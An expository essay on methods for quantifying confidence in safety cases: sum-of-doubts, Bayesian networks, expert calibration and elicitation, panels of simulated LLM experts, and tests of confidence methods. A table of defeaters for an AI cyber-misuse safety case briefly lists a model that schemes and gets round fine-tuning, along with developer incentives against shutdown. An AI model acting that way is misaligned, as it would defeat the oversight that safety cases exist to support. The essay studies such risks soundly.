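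An earlier network tests the idea of multiplying doubts. A British defence standard had suggested supporting a safety claim with both a logical proof and statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked how much confidence the combination would provide. The safety claim was that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One "leg" of evidence was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a successful check of the system against its specification. Littlewood and Wright assumed pessimistically that if the oracle judging the test results is wrong, it never reports a failure, and that any system passes a check against a wrong specification.

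Here are the doubts from two of their examples, each with 4,602 tests. The last column multiplies the doubts from the separate legs.

| Specification and oracle | Verification only | Testing only | Both | Doubts multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| Tend not to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

In both cases, the second leg reduces the doubt, but by much less than multiplying would suggest. Littlewood and Wright describe the association in the second example as positive, but the probabilities they list make it negative. That should favour the combination, yet the doubt is still three times the product. This is because the starting assumptions put the doubt at only about 0.20 before either leg. Both separate figures include that low starting doubt, so multiplying them counts it twice. If the two legs were independent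 once we knew whether the claim was true, the odds formula would give a doubt of about 0.07. The negative association lowers this to 0.045.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a favorable result can reduce confidence. In one example, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence in the claim from 80% to 99.96%. A successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests lowers it. Multiplying the doubts would have given more than 99.99%.

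This happens because, in this example, fewer than one system in 100 would pass verification against a correct specification, while every system would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle here, so the successful tests also lose most of their value as evidence.

Littlewood and Wright concede that real experts might never hold beliefs like these. They also prove that, in their model, adding successful tests can't reduce confidence that a system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass. But adding successful tests can reduce confidence in the weaker claim. Littlewood and Wright found this by working through the algebra of a deliberately simple network with twelve adjustable parameters, and they doubt that people who only ran the numbers through software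 would notice or understand such effects.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps whose subclaims have complicated dependencies, and their simpler rules for the rest. Software can't build the network from a safety case, because the argument doesn't record that a mistake in the specification could mislead both the programmers and the people who check their work. A person has to identify that dependency and add it to the network.

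## When is the sum of doubts too low?

The sum of doubts can be too low if the argument lacks a premise it needs, or if assessors are too sure of the premises it has. If the premises entail the conclusion and the doubts in them are correct, the sum can't be lower than the doubt in the conclusion.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). Inspectors had counted the bullet holes in aircraft that returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. These counts seem to show that the fuselage needs armour more than the engines. Hardly anyone would doubt the counts, so the doubts in the premises add up to almost nothing. Yet the conclusion was wrong, because the aircraft with heavy engine damage hadn't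 come back. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes.

The argument needed another premise, that the aircraft inspected were typical of all the aircraft hit. Without it, the step isn't deductive and the sum-of-doubts rule doesn't apply. To repair the rule, let $A$ stand for "all the stated premises are true" and $C$ for the conclusion. If $C$ is false, then either some premise is false too or all of them are true, so

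$$P(\neg C) = P(\neg A \wedge \neg C) + P(A \wedge \neg C) \;\le\; d_1 + \dots + d_n + P(A \wedge \neg C).$$

The extra term, $P(A \wedge \neg C)$, is the probability that every premise holds but the conclusion is false. It is zero for a deductive step, but it made up nearly all of the doubt in the argument about armour.

When the engineer forgot to ask whether the fire pump's tank had water, the calculated doubt fell from 10% to 8%. The extra term corrects this. If the five remaining premises are true and the pump still delivers nothing, the tank must have no water, which has a probability of at most 2%. Adding this to the 8% brings the limit back to 10%.

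We can fill in the 2% only because we know what the engineer forgot. Normally nobody knows, so the term is hard to estimate. It equals $P(A) \times P(\neg C \mid A)$, so an assessor has to imagine that every premise is true and then judge how likely the system is to still be unsafe. The evidence in the case helps little, because people collected it to support the premises they had thought of.

A side-claim about completeness gives this judgement a place in the argument. Suppose that a side-claim $W$ and the other premises together entail the conclusion. Then $W$ must be false whenever the other premises are true and the conclusion is false, so

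$$P(A \wedge \neg C) \;\le\; \text{doubt}(W).$$

Adding the doubt in $W$ therefore covers the gap, though the doubt is sometimes much larger than the gap. For example, the side-claim "The list of hazards is complete" is false if the analysts missed any hazard, even a harmless one. If there is a 20% chance that they missed something, and a 10% chance that such an omission makes the system unsafe, the side-claim adds 20% to the sum although the gap is only about 2%.

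The side-claim makes the judgement about missed hazards visible, but someone still has to supply the 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby would support the side-claim with evidence that the analysts diligently used a well-accepted method, and they would judge the method partly by its historical record. This is sensible because we can count past failures. If 10 of the last 50 analyses turned out to have missed a hazard, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate. However, even a diligent analysis can miss a hazard, so the inference from diligence to completeness is also open to doubt.

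The sum may omit a concern that nobody has turned into a claim. Clarissa/ASCE lets users mark a step as inductive but attaches no meaning to the mark. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report lets a residual concern stand for a missing part of the argument. Their method also allows an assessor to leave that concern out of the calculation, which sets the extra term in the sum to zero.

Barrett and colleagues point out that their own argument about novel cyberattacks may have a gap, because it considers only monetary harm. If an attack disabled hospitals but cost less than $1 billion, the premises could all be true and the claim that the system poses no risk from novel attacks would still be false. They also describe a problem that a better list wouldn't solve, which is that any remaining doubt about the monitoring calls for a risk assessment of the same unknown attacks it is meant to catch. They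 suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system's safety depends less on predicting what will happen.

To find missing premises, they recommend challengers from inside the team, from elsewhere in the organisation and from outside it, because people who write a safety case want it to succeed. In a "pre-mortem", for example, reviewers suppose that the case has failed and look for the most likely reason. An outside review of one missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. A review that finds no gaps should lower the doubt only to the extent that similar reviews have usually found the gaps that existed.

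### Doubts that are too small

Suppose an argument has ten leaves and the assessors give each a doubt of 1%, when the evidence justifies a doubt of 5%. The doubts add up to 10%, but they should add up to 50%. The errors would partly cancel if some doubts were too low and others too high, but they add up when the assessors are overconfident about every leaf.

Assessors are well calibrated if the claims they hold with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten, and likewise at other levels. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measured the calibration of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials made over 60,000 judgements on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely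 certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

If safety assessors were this overconfident, three leaves with a stated doubt of 10% each would have a real doubt of 43% each. The total would be 129% instead of 30%, so the rule would guarantee nothing. Safety assessors probably do better, because an engineer studies the evidence for a claim before judging it, while Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that found Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. But when leaf doubts are around 1%, even mild overconfidence matters.

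The wording of a question also affects the probability people give. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110%, the same total as Jon's father's 0.80 and 0.30. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Assessors of a safety case usually judge how likely each claim is to be true, a wording that favours the claim. An inflation of 5 percentage points, half the excess Friedman found, would be five times as large as a doubt of 1%. A simple precaution is to ask some assessors how likely the claim is to be false.

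Before they began, some officials spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average squared error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but both groups did worse than they would have done by answering "50%" to every question, which scores 0.250.

Experts are often overconfident in their own fields as well. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts of quantities whose true values are known. For each quantity, the experts gave a range that they thought the true value had a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. The true value should therefore lie outside the range one time in ten, but the true values cluster at the extremes of the experts' ranges.

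Experts also tend to be wrong about the same things. In one of the studies, 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions with known answers. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of 18 experts' ranges. Across all questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. So if one assessor gives a leaf too little doubt, a second assessor may well do the same.

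Checking a very small doubt takes many settled claims. Suppose an assessor held ten claims with 99% confidence. If the assessor is well calibrated, there is a 90% chance that all ten were true. If the doubt should have been 5%, that chance is still 60%. With 100 claims, we would expect one to be false in the first case and five in the second, so the two cases are easier to tell apart. To check the 99.93% confidence needed for each leaf of a 70-leaf argument, we would want thousands of claims.

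### Evidence for something we already believed

Overconfidence can also enter through what assessors believed before they saw the evidence, as with the software that was very probably correct even before it passed its tests. To expose this, Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to measure how much the evidence $E$ supports the claim $C$ before they record $P(C \mid E)$. Two of the measures they discuss are

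$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}, \qquad \text{Good}(C,E) = \log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

John Maynard Keynes's measure compares the probability of a claim after the evidence with its probability before. I. J. Good's measure compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Irrelevant evidence scores zero on both.

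In the software example, correct software has a 98.53% chance of passing and incorrect software has a 33.07% chance. For this example, the table shows how a pass changes the beliefs of two assessors with different starting points. Logarithms are to base 10.

| Confidence before the tests | Confidence after | Doubt that goes into the sum | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.47 |
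| 50% | 74.9% | 25.1% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Good's measure is the same in both rows because the same tests triple the odds that the software is correct, whatever the starting odds. But the doubt that goes into the sum is about fifty times larger for the assessor who started at 50%. If the other assessor's starting confidence of 98.5% was wishful thinking, the resulting doubt of 0.5% is far too low. A modest score on Good's measure next to a very high confidence is a reason to ask what justified the starting confidence. This is especially important when a good impression of the developers has raised the starting confidence in every leaf, because all the doubts in the sum will then be too low.

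Keynes's measure needs more care. It is tiny in the top row partly because confidence had almost no room to rise, and even conclusive evidence would have scored only 0.007. Bloomfield and Rushby like it as a check on consistency, because Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose the assessor in the top row also says the software had an 80% chance of passing its tests. The ratio on the left is 1.01 and the one on the right is 1.23, so at least one of the assessor's figures must be wrong.

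Neither measure can replace the probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects every case but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result scores 1 on Good's measure, more than twice as much as the software tests, yet the patient has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. (People asked to estimate this chance answer 85% on average.) An assessor therefore uses a confirmation measure only to decide whether to accept the evidence, and then puts $1 - P(C \mid E)$ into the sum.

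### Delphi panels and weighted experts

Structured elicitation is a way of asking experts for probabilities, designed to limit their biases. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts make separate estimates and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each question, experts give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a number.

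Agreement within a panel doesn't show that the panel is right. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares two human panels that estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. An assessor who needs to know whether a doubt is 1% or 5% can't rely on a method whose results vary that much between panels.

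The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. A perfectly calibrated expert's ranges divide the true values in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$: below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it. If the actual proportions over $n$ questions are $s$, the mismatch is

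$$2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The model approximates it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts answer ten questions each. If one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, the score is about 0.83. If the other's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, the score is about 0.002, so that expert has almost no influence. The model also gives more weight to experts with narrower ranges, but experts usually differ much more in calibration than in this respect.

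The results are encouraging, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) started from a simple combination of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on this by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. So most of the gain came from asking experts for their uncertainty and using it. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 test questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that performance weights reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. An "optimised" version of the weights gained little or nothing.

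Adding more experts may not help. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in experts' single best guesses have very fat tails, meaning enormous errors are not especially rare. Averages of such guesses may never converge, however many experts contribute.

Test questions are hard to find for a safety case. Most leaves are yes-or-no claims, so assessors would need a set of similar claims from earlier systems that are now known to be true or false. Ten questions are enough to identify an expert whose ranges miss the truth more than half the time, but showing whether a 1% doubt should have been 5% takes far more.

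### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues replaced the human panel with language models. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Unlike Cooke's weights, which depend on accuracy, these weights can favour a copy that is consistently wrong.

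Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated. The researchers point out that the comparison favoured the humans, who sometimes had more than six months of additional news.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, though. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. Nane and Cooke describe two imaginary forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using the same mix of probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a forecast below 50%, it rains on 1% of the days, and when the forecast is above 50%, it rains on 99% of them. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but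 much better at telling wet days from dry ones, and has about half the squared error of the first.

The sum of doubts benefits mainly from calibration. If an assessor gives every leaf the correct average doubt, the total will be right even if the assessor can't tell strong leaves from weak ones. Telling them apart is a separate skill, and Barrett and colleagues needed the panel to have it because they wanted to use the panel's probabilities partly to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Better calibration is little evidence that the panel can rank defeaters.

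These are its estimates for eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template:

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the system down | 67% |
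| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see all the ways others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour. It does make the figures reproducible, but it can't show that they are accurate, because every run used the same model. Seven of the eight estimates are within 11 points of each other, which is less informative if the panel tends to avoid extreme answers. The table words some of the defeaters only as claims that something "may" happen. Such claims are almost certainly true, so it isn't clear what the 71% is the probability of.

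The eight probabilities add up to 4.95, so if we take them at face value, we should expect about five of the defeaters to hold. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to reduce or remove most of them. The Metaculus test makes the panel a plausible source of rough estimates for claims about future events. The test didn't cover safety claims, or whether the panel can distinguish 99% from 95%.

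### Later panels

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models on questions closer to safety assessment. Panels of five simulated experts predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and true success rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the average of the other results. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions became nearly useless, so the panels were using what they knew about the agents.

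The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found a larger problem. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so no more than 44% of the time for any combination of model and reasoning effort, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

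Giving one model several roles adds little variety to its answers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware with models as the experts, experts with different roles but the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing each other's answers. Experts with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Fifty copies of one model therefore provide far fewer than fifty independent opinions. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models.

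The written reasons also helped the researchers find a misread question. Both panels gave surprisingly low estimates for the size of ransom payments, and their reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all successful attacks instead of the average over attacks where the victim paid. The researchers reworded the question and asked it again, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. Even a well-calibrated assessor can give a leaf the wrong doubt by misreading its claim, though in this case the misreading was easy to find and fix.

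Simulated experts can also be weighted by their performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's approach to a group of language models and found that it gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it wasn't best on every measure. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* corrected the overconfident intervals by making them two to five times wider, which brought their coverage close to the intended 95%. Working out how much to widen them required at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject.

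Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered domain experts, skilled forecasters and simulated experts as sources of estimates. They questioned whether forecasting skill would carry over to such technical and novel subjects. Testing any of these sources on questions with known answers would help to settle whether it estimates well on such subjects. For the claim that staff will take an AI system offline within a day, unannounced shutdown drills are the obvious way to get those answers.

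## How does the rule fare in tests of confidence methods?

Calibration studies test the probabilities that people put into a safety argument, but a method can also combine those probabilities incorrectly. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence. They published a journal version in 2017.

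Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one takes weighted averages. The study didn't include the sum of doubts, because Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it some years later, but we can apply the same kinds of test to it.

Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the worked example published by each method's designers. They then altered it, for instance by adding hazards or replacing good evidence with bad, and looked for implausible results. They kept the designers' formulas and weights where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misapplying the method. One absurd result is enough to show that a method can't be trusted in every case, though a sensible result on one example is only weak evidence for it.

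They found that nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the last had an example that wasn't suited to alteration. Bloomfield and Rushby slightly overstate the result when they say the study shows that all the methods it examined can go wrong.

### Good evidence that hides bad evidence

A method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues scores how well the evidence shows that each hazard is under control, then averages the scores. Graydon and Holloway gave it 21 hazards with scores of about 0.80 each, and the overall score was 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, making the proof worthless, and cut that hazard's score to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still passed. An analyst who looked only at the overall score might never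 investigate the faulty proof.

To try this on the sum of doubts, suppose that a claim needs twenty subclaims, and that we have 99% confidence in nineteen of them and 10% in the last. The average confidence is

$$\frac{19 \times 0.99 + 0.10}{20} \approx 0.946,$$

while the doubts add up to

$$19 \times 0.01 + 0.90 = 1.09.$$

The average is 94.6%, but the rule guarantees no confidence at all. If we had 99% confidence in all twenty subclaims, the average would be 99% and the rule would guarantee 80%. The bad subclaim therefore reduces the guarantee from 80% to zero, while the average falls by only about four points. The larger drop is right here, since the chance that all twenty subclaims are true can't be higher than our 10% confidence in the bad one.

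Graydon and Holloway also tested a Bayesian network that Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had used for the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Raising the 85% to 99.9% gave 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.4%. Graydon and Holloway found it implausible that someone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident in the system. Confidence stays this high because, even when the list is incomplete, the network puts the probability that the premises are inadequate at no more than one in five.

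With 90% combined confidence in the subclaims, the sum of doubts and the product rule respond very differently from the network:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Network | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | at least 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | at least 75% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% | at least 0 |

Bloomfield and Rushby run the same test with 0.01% instead of 0.1%, which doesn't change the last entry. The rule passes this test as long as readers don't take the zero as a prediction that the system is unsafe.

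### Cutting a claim into smaller pieces

The number of hazards in a safety case depends partly on how analysts describe them. Analysts might list a sticking valve as one hazard or as a separate hazard for each season. Graydon and Holloway argue that such choices shouldn't change our confidence much if the system and the evidence stay the same.

Shuichiro Yamamoto's method, which averages ratings from −2 to 2, fails this test. In Graydon and Holloway's example, the evidence that nine hazards are under control is excellent, and the only evidence about the tenth is an engineer's opinion that it probably isn't. The claim that the system is safe gets 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". If the analysts describe the first nine hazards as one, the rating drops to 1.25, or "satisfied".

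Graydon and Holloway's more dramatic example contains an arithmetic error. In the test of Ayoub's method, they merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, leaving three, and reported that the overall score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. But the average of the three scores (0.80, 0.05 and 0.815) is 0.555. Dividing their total by 21, the original number of hazards, gives the printed 0.079. A fall to 0.555 is still large for a change of labels. However, they report that the argument fails, and with a score of 0.555 it would still seem to pass by their standard, which compares the score with the remaining uncertainty.

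Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with two subclaims, held with 95% and 50% confidence, and then replace the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each. The average rises from 72.5% to 90.9%. The sum of doubts moves in the opposite direction:

| Subclaims | Average | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 95%, one at 50% | 72.5% | 47.5% | at least 45% |
| Ten at 95%, one at 50% | 90.9% | 29.9% | at least 0 |

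Neither change is reasonable if the ten subclaims only restate the original one. The average rewards the developers for dividing the claim they are confident about, while the sum of doubts penalises them. Penalising them is at least cautious, but it could discourage people from writing a detailed argument.

Should we still have 95% confidence in each of the ten pieces? If a claim $X$ is true exactly when all its pieces $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are true, then

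$$\text{doubt}(X) \;\le\; \text{doubt}(X_1) + \dots + \text{doubt}(X_n) \;\le\; n \times \text{doubt}(X).$$

The left-hand inequality is the sum-of-doubts rule. The right-hand one holds because $X$ is false whenever any piece is false, so no piece can be more doubtful than $X$. Dividing a claim with a doubt of 5% into ten pieces can therefore leave the total at 5%, or raise it to as much as 50%, depending on how the pieces could fail:

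| How the ten pieces could fail | Doubt in each piece | Total for the ten | Overall guarantee, with the 50% subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one at a time | 0.5% | 5% | 45% |
| Independently | 0.51% | 5.1% | 44.9% |
| Only all together | 5% | 50% | 0 |

So dividing a claim into smaller ones does little harm if the doubt about each piece is smaller too. If the doubts can't shrink because one cause would make all the pieces false, the remedy is to add that cause to the argument as a shared leaf and count it once.

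In practice, assessors may not assign smaller doubts to the parts of a claim even when they should. On Bloomfield and Rushby's suggested scale for turning words into numbers, "very confident" means 99%. An expert who is very confident in a claim will probably be very confident in each of its ten parts too. Because the scale has no word for 99.9%, the total doubt then rises from 1% to 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived, and reply that arguments usually divide in natural places and that confidence in the pieces will adjust. If developers split one test campaign into ten, for instance, each small campaign justifies less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence, but when a claim is divided, confidence in each piece should stay the same or rise, because "this valve opens" is at least as likely as "all ten valves open". To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence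 in each of the ten pieces would have to fall to about 75%, which is impossible if we are 95% confident that all ten are true.

A better defence of the average is that the original subclaim's weight should be divided among its ten pieces. If each piece gets 5% and the other subclaim keeps its 50%, the average stays at 72.5%. But Graydon and Holloway note that the designers used equal weights whenever they gave weights for hazards in their examples, and that they didn't explain how to choose others.

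### Many small doubts and one large one

A method by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski is closer to the sum of doubts, because for some arguments it multiplies the assessor's beliefs in the premises. Graydon and Holloway tried it on a system with twenty hazards. They were certain that four were under control, had "very high confidence" about thirteen and had "high confidence" about the other three. The method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. It gave the same result when they were certain about nineteen hazards and had almost no evidence about the twentieth.

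One objection to the rule is that a small doubt about each hazard shouldn't become a large doubt about the system. Another is that the case with a serious gap shouldn't look like the case with ordinary imperfections. Any threshold that rejected the first would also reject the second.

The sum of doubts has the same problem. Twenty hazards with a doubt of 5% each give a total of 1, and so do nineteen hazards that are certainly under control and one that definitely isn't. Leaving the total uncapped doesn't separate the two cases. We can tell them apart by also reporting the upper limit on the chance that every hazard is under control, which is the confidence in the weakest premise. That chance is between 0 and 95% in the first case and exactly 0 in the second.

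The complaint about small doubts is less convincing. If the twenty doubts of 5% are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one hazard isn't under control. This follows from the figures, even if it feels implausible. Graydon and Holloway's tests depend on a reader's sense of what is plausible. That sense works well when a worthless proof barely affects the score, but it is a poor guide to how quickly many small doubts build up.

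Another of Graydon and Holloway's tests shows that the rule leaves out how often failures of each severity occur. One method, from the European SERENE project, describes how often a system's failures occur separately from how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities. In one, the worst failures are the rarest, and in the other they are the most common. The second system is about a million times as risky, but the method can't distinguish the two.

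The plain sum of doubts can't distinguish such cases either, because the total is the same whether the larger doubt is about a premise that would be dangerous if false or one that would be harmless. The remedy is again to multiply each doubt by the chance of an accident if its premise is false, and then add the results.

### Does judging soundness first rescue the numbers?

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that most of these tests couldn't happen in Assurance 2.0. Assessors would never accept a subclaim at 10%, so its parent would count as unsupported and the assessment would stop until somebody repaired the case. The same applies to a hazard list that nobody trusts. Barrett and colleagues likewise call the separate check of soundness a key strength of the method, because probabilities are badly suited to checking an argument's logic.

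This is a convincing defence of the procedure. Graydon and Holloway themselves say that masking isn't necessarily fatal, provided nobody relies on the calculated figure alone to find problems. They were testing whether such figures could justify putting a system into service, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't use the figures for that.

It is a much weaker defence of the formulas, because the assessors find the bad premises and the calculation does not. If they remove every case with a bad premise before calculating anything, an average also passes the masking tests, and so would a formula that always gave 95%.

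The reply also covers only defects that somebody has noticed. In the theorem prover example, the analysts knew that the proof was worthless. If they had missed the mistake, they would have accepted the premise with high confidence, and no formula could have corrected them. Another of Graydon and Holloway's examples shows how easily a review can check the wrong thing. Under a method by Sunil Nair and colleagues, a reviewer checks whether different people wrote and checked the hazard log, whether they have a named manager and attended the right workshops, and whether there is information on their competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get full marks, because the last criterion requires only that the information exists.

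The choice of formula still matters after the bad premises are removed. Suppose assessors accept any premise in which they have at least 90% confidence, and they accept nineteen at 99% and one at 90%. The average is 98.6%, less than half a point lower than if all twenty were at 99%. The sum of doubts lowers the guarantee from 80% to 71%, and the weak premise accounts for 10 of the 29 points of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that one purpose of the numbers is to reveal claims that assessors accepted with less certainty than the rest. The sum of doubts does this better than the average, which is a good reason to keep it as a warning sign, as they do.

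Judging soundness first doesn't help with dividing claims either. Suppose two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 90%, both high enough to accept. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average from 92.5% to 94.5% but lowers the confidence guaranteed by the sum of doubts from 85% to 40%. Both versions pass the soundness check, so the assessors still have to notice that the ten doubts overlap.

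The soundness check therefore removes the tests in which one premise is plainly bad, and leaves those about division and accumulation. It also makes the result depend heavily on a judgement that itself needs testing. We would want to know how often assessors agree that an argument is sound, and how often they miss a planted defect.

### What practitioners think

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases. One was favourable to quantitative methods, thirteen were unfavourable and five expressed no clear view. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the interviews, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that the methods produce trustworthy results. The most common ways of gaining confidence were review by colleagues, searching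 for defeaters and working through checklists.

Those habits resemble the part of Assurance 2.0 that comes before the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simple calculations used alongside such reviews will ease the doubts. The sum of doubts is simple, since it needs one figure per leaf. By Graydon and Holloway's count, Zhao's method needs twelve network nodes and nine probabilities for every step of the argument, and Nair's needs a diagram of at least 51 elements for every piece of evidence. A full safety case may have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence.

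But simplicity doesn't answer the participants' objections, because the rule still produces a single figure for the top claim. A list of the leaves, ordered by doubt, would preserve more of the detail they were afraid of losing.

The interviews show whether people are likely to use these methods, but very little about whether the methods work. Graydon and Holloway make the same point about a survey with the opposite result, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that Nair's method would lead to more accurate assessments. They had just watched a presentation about the method, and nobody had shown that the experts could judge its accuracy. The 13 sceptics in the later interviews hadn't seen evidence about accuracy either, because hardly any existed.

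### Has anyone compared the numbers with accidents?

Apparently no one has compared the confidence these methods calculate with how systems performed in service. Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical assessments of any of the twelve methods: the survey of Nair's method, and an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 Master's students rated the conclusions of short arguments. The students' ratings differed from the method's by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier ratings. That is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same ratings to set the method's parameters, and the students may have been wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report mentions further surveys, experiments and interviews about what users think, but no comparison with performance in service.

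Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of study. Researchers could check whether different people get similar figures from the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar figures. They could also collect old safety cases and see whether systems with higher calculated confidence had fewer accidents.

The sum-of-doubts rule is likely to do poorly on different arguments for the same system. Suppose two engineers write arguments for the same pump, one with six leaves and the other with twenty. If both engineers are 99% confident in every leaf, the rule guarantees at least 94% confidence for the first argument and at least 80% for the second.

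Comparing confidence figures with accident records would be slow, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Suppose a method gives 99% confidence that each of 20 systems has no critical fault, and 90% for each of another 20. Even if the figures are exactly right, the faults are independent and every fault is eventually discovered, there is about a 10% chance that neither group contains a faulty system, in which case the study would find no difference between them.

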